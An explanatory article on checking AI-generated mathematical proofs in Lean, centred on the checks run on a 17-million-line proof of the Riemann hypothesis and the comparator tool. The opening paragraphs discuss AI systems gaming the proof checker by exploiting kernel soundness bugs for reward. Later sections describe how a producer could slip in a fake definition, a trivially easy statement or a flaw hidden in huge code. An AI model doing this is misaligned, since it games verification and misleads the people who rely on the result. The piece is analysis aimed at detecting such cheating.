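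A system that earns a reward for each accepted proof earns the same reward when the checker accepts a false one, so training will encourage such attempts if exploiting an error is easier than finding a valid proof. Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks this may have happened already, because it's unclear whether OpenAI found all the errors it reported on purpose or discovered some when a model cheated. That is speculation, and de Moura's postmortem describes a deliberate search.

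The other author, Thomas, writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat and people to find more soundness errors, but thinks the Lean community will notice quickly. A false proof that the kernel accepts tends to fail other tests. For example, if someone prints the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code and reads it back in, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Investigators can also examine the exported proof in many ways without running any of the producer's code. Thomas is more worried about very large proofs, because a language model can easily write 100 million lines in which to hide something.

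The two have bet 256 dollars, which the loser will give to a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community's forum, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be an error in Lean, but Max also wins if the proof is valid and the statement is subtly wrong, which even a perfect kernel couldn't detect.

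## Checking the Riemann hypothesis: a 17-million-line proof and a short statement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines without comments. The next day, before anyone had read the proof, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

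Their certificate answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the blog Xena eight days before the release. Buzzard thinks people should ask them whenever someone says that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

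The first is Pollack's question of which theorem has a proof, and the others divide up the question of whether the proof is valid.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero in it

Only a person can answer the first question. Buzzard's example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem avoids this mistake. Its final theorem, printed in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), also requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

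As with the specifications for sorting, a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous than one that makes it false. Suppose someone remembers to exclude 0 but accidentally adds the condition c < a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ and can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, so a producer could prove the statement in a few lines. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't help anyone prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

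The second question is harder than it sounds, because checking a very large proof takes a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Fermat proof, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

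### The statement in Mathlib

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis existed before the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it to Mathlib along with the theory it depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints the two-line definition.

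The zeta function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. If the real part is greater than 1, the function's value is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s. The places where the function equals 0 determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The table gives the whole definition in order, with the meaning of each part:

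| Part of the definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | "RiemannHypothesis" is the name of the following statement |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in this series, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

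As in Automath, a proof of this statement is a function, which here takes s and proofs of the three conditions. The underscores mean that those proofs don't need names.

The second condition excludes the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. Without it the hypothesis would be false, because the zeta function is 0 at −2. The definition uses n + 1 instead of n because n can be 0, which is also the problem with Buzzard's Fermat statement. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined. A Lean function must have a value for every input, so Mathlib's version has a value at 1, and the condition makes that value irrelevant.

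A reader of these lines must still trust the definition of `riemannZeta` and the definitions it depends on. Specialists in Lean and number theory have examined them, and Loeffler and Stoll's project also used them to prove a known theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. A proof that two independent formalizations agree would be further evidence, but Loeffler and Stoll had not tried to prove theirs equivalent to one by Gomes and Kontorovich.

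The Riemann hypothesis also has an equivalent form, Robin's inequality, that doesn't mention the zeta function. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the new proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. A sceptic can understand the inequality without complex numbers, and comparator has confirmed its proof too.

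### A day of checking

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of one set of checks on the day of the release. The proof consists of 175,187 modules, or separate Lean files. Exported as plain data, it takes up about 61.6 gigabytes.

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all the modules | 16:43 | No errors |
| Rechecking every compiled module with Lean's official kernel | About 18:17 | All accepted |
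| Checking the exported proof with nanoda | 19:05 | Accepted after 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| Checking the exported proof with con-leche | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Checking every compiled module with lean4lean | About 21:55 | All accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

The proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty type, and one lets it treat related objects as equal. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, but records the gap as an additional axiom. Since this proof depends on only the three standard axioms, it has no such gaps.

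Con-leche, whose own soundness proof was only months old, did not accept the proof at the first attempt. The version supplied with Lean gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the types in the proof, but a newer version supported that type.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein also used it to repeat most of them at the University of Waterloo, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The producer's own model was therefore used to check the proof, which would be a serious weakness if others had to trust the reports. But both mathematicians published what others need to repeat their checks, and dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Someone also obtained the same file by compiling the code in a sandbox, so it is unlikely that code in the proof had tampered with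 the export.

The certificate of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, however, runs of that kernel on the export were still in progress the next morning, and Buzzard had been waiting for the full comparator run. The official kernel had already accepted every module separately, and other kernels had accepted the whole export, so a late rejection would have been very surprising.

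Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four that extend it to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and after five hours all six had accepted it. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check with the sandbox and got the same result, so anyone who still doubted the 17-million-line proof could rely on the shorter one instead.

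### Whether it was the theorem people asked for

Buzzard's third question matters because a name in a Lean file doesn't guarantee that the definition behind it is the standard one. A dishonest producer could define its own function called `riemannZeta` whose value is always 1, then state a theorem that looks exactly like the real Riemann hypothesis. Because this function is never 0, any claim about where all its zeros lie is vacuously true, and the theorem can be proved in one line.

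Comparator prevents this by starting from the user's own statement. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, calls the user's file the *challenge* and the producer's file the *solution*. Comparator compares the statement in the two files, along with every definition it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, this includes the zeta function, the complex numbers, and whatever their definitions mention, down to Lean's basic types. The false zeta function would fail this comparison. Comparator checks the axioms and hands the proof to the kernel only if everything matches.

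The challenge for the Riemann hypothesis imports only Mathlib. Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in compiling the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. Con-leche's own program for matching statements agreed with comparator on all five theorems. The exported challenge contains 51,692 definitions and other declarations, while the exported proof contains almost 1.5 million. People have to trust the meaning of the declarations in the challenge, most of which are also used by thousands of other proofs, but they can rely on the kernels to check the rest.

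Lean's instructions warn users not to compile the solution before running comparator, because hostile code could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one. The check also depends on a working sandbox and at least one correct kernel.

Comparator is less useful if the user leaves part of the statement blank. Suppose a user doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a proof of "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X", where the producer fills in X. The user expects "true" or "false", but the producer can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts it because the challenge doesn't rule it out. The documentation therefore calls for another check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge has such blanks.

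### Statements that are hard to read

Few recent theorems have formal statements as easy to find and read as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October collection has Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who checked only that the code compiled would wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the main theorems of these papers.

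Other theorems are hard even to state. Finite simple groups are the basic components of all finite symmetries, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. Their classification states that each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them are definitions that determine what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib yet, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked their AI-generated definitions.

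Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument has some force, although it sounds circular. If the library had defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But the argument applies only to mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition were so loose that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but almost worthless, and it would be easier to prove. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for mistakes of this kind.

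A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib. If an AI system proved the conjecture, people might take longer to check those lines than computers would take to check the proof.

By this standard, the Riemann hypothesis was close to ideal. Its statement is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over a century before anyone wrote it in Lean. The formal version had been public for more than a year, so Claude could not substitute an easier one. Mathematics also needs no world model, because an object like the zeta function is fully determined by its definition. A proof about a water treatment plant, by contrast, depends on whether the equations describe the actual water. For the Riemann hypothesis, the only physical things involved are the computers that run the checkers.

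### A theorem that nobody could explain

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a kernel's verdict. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced on the same day by how well people had understood them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which people can read, ranks first. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations ranks second; its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranks last. All three have Lean versions, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain they are.

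Alpöge also had a written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, but chose not to publish it. As Maier notes, Alpöge had openly said that large parts of the argument were still unfamiliar, and nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. Sernau's shorter version didn't solve this problem either. It comes in two editions, and the one meant for reading has about 300,000 lines.

If there had also been a written proof, the Lean check would not necessarily have shown that it was correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. The paper shows that the two proofs don't correspond, so a successful check of one is no evidence for the other. Asher found milder differences between Anthropic's Fermat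 proof and the published work. Anthropic's proof follows the classical strategy, but some of its intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions.

On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician had been judging it the older way, by reading it, for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's readers could follow the argument well enough to say where they thought it went wrong, whereas Alpöge's proof came with a reliable verdict but very little to read.

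People immediately began working backwards from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into 14 components. Most of the difficulty is in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The remaining steps derive the hypothesis from this estimate by fairly well-understood methods.

Rubinstein wrote a longer guide with the help of three AI systems. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar inequality about primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, stated in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright.
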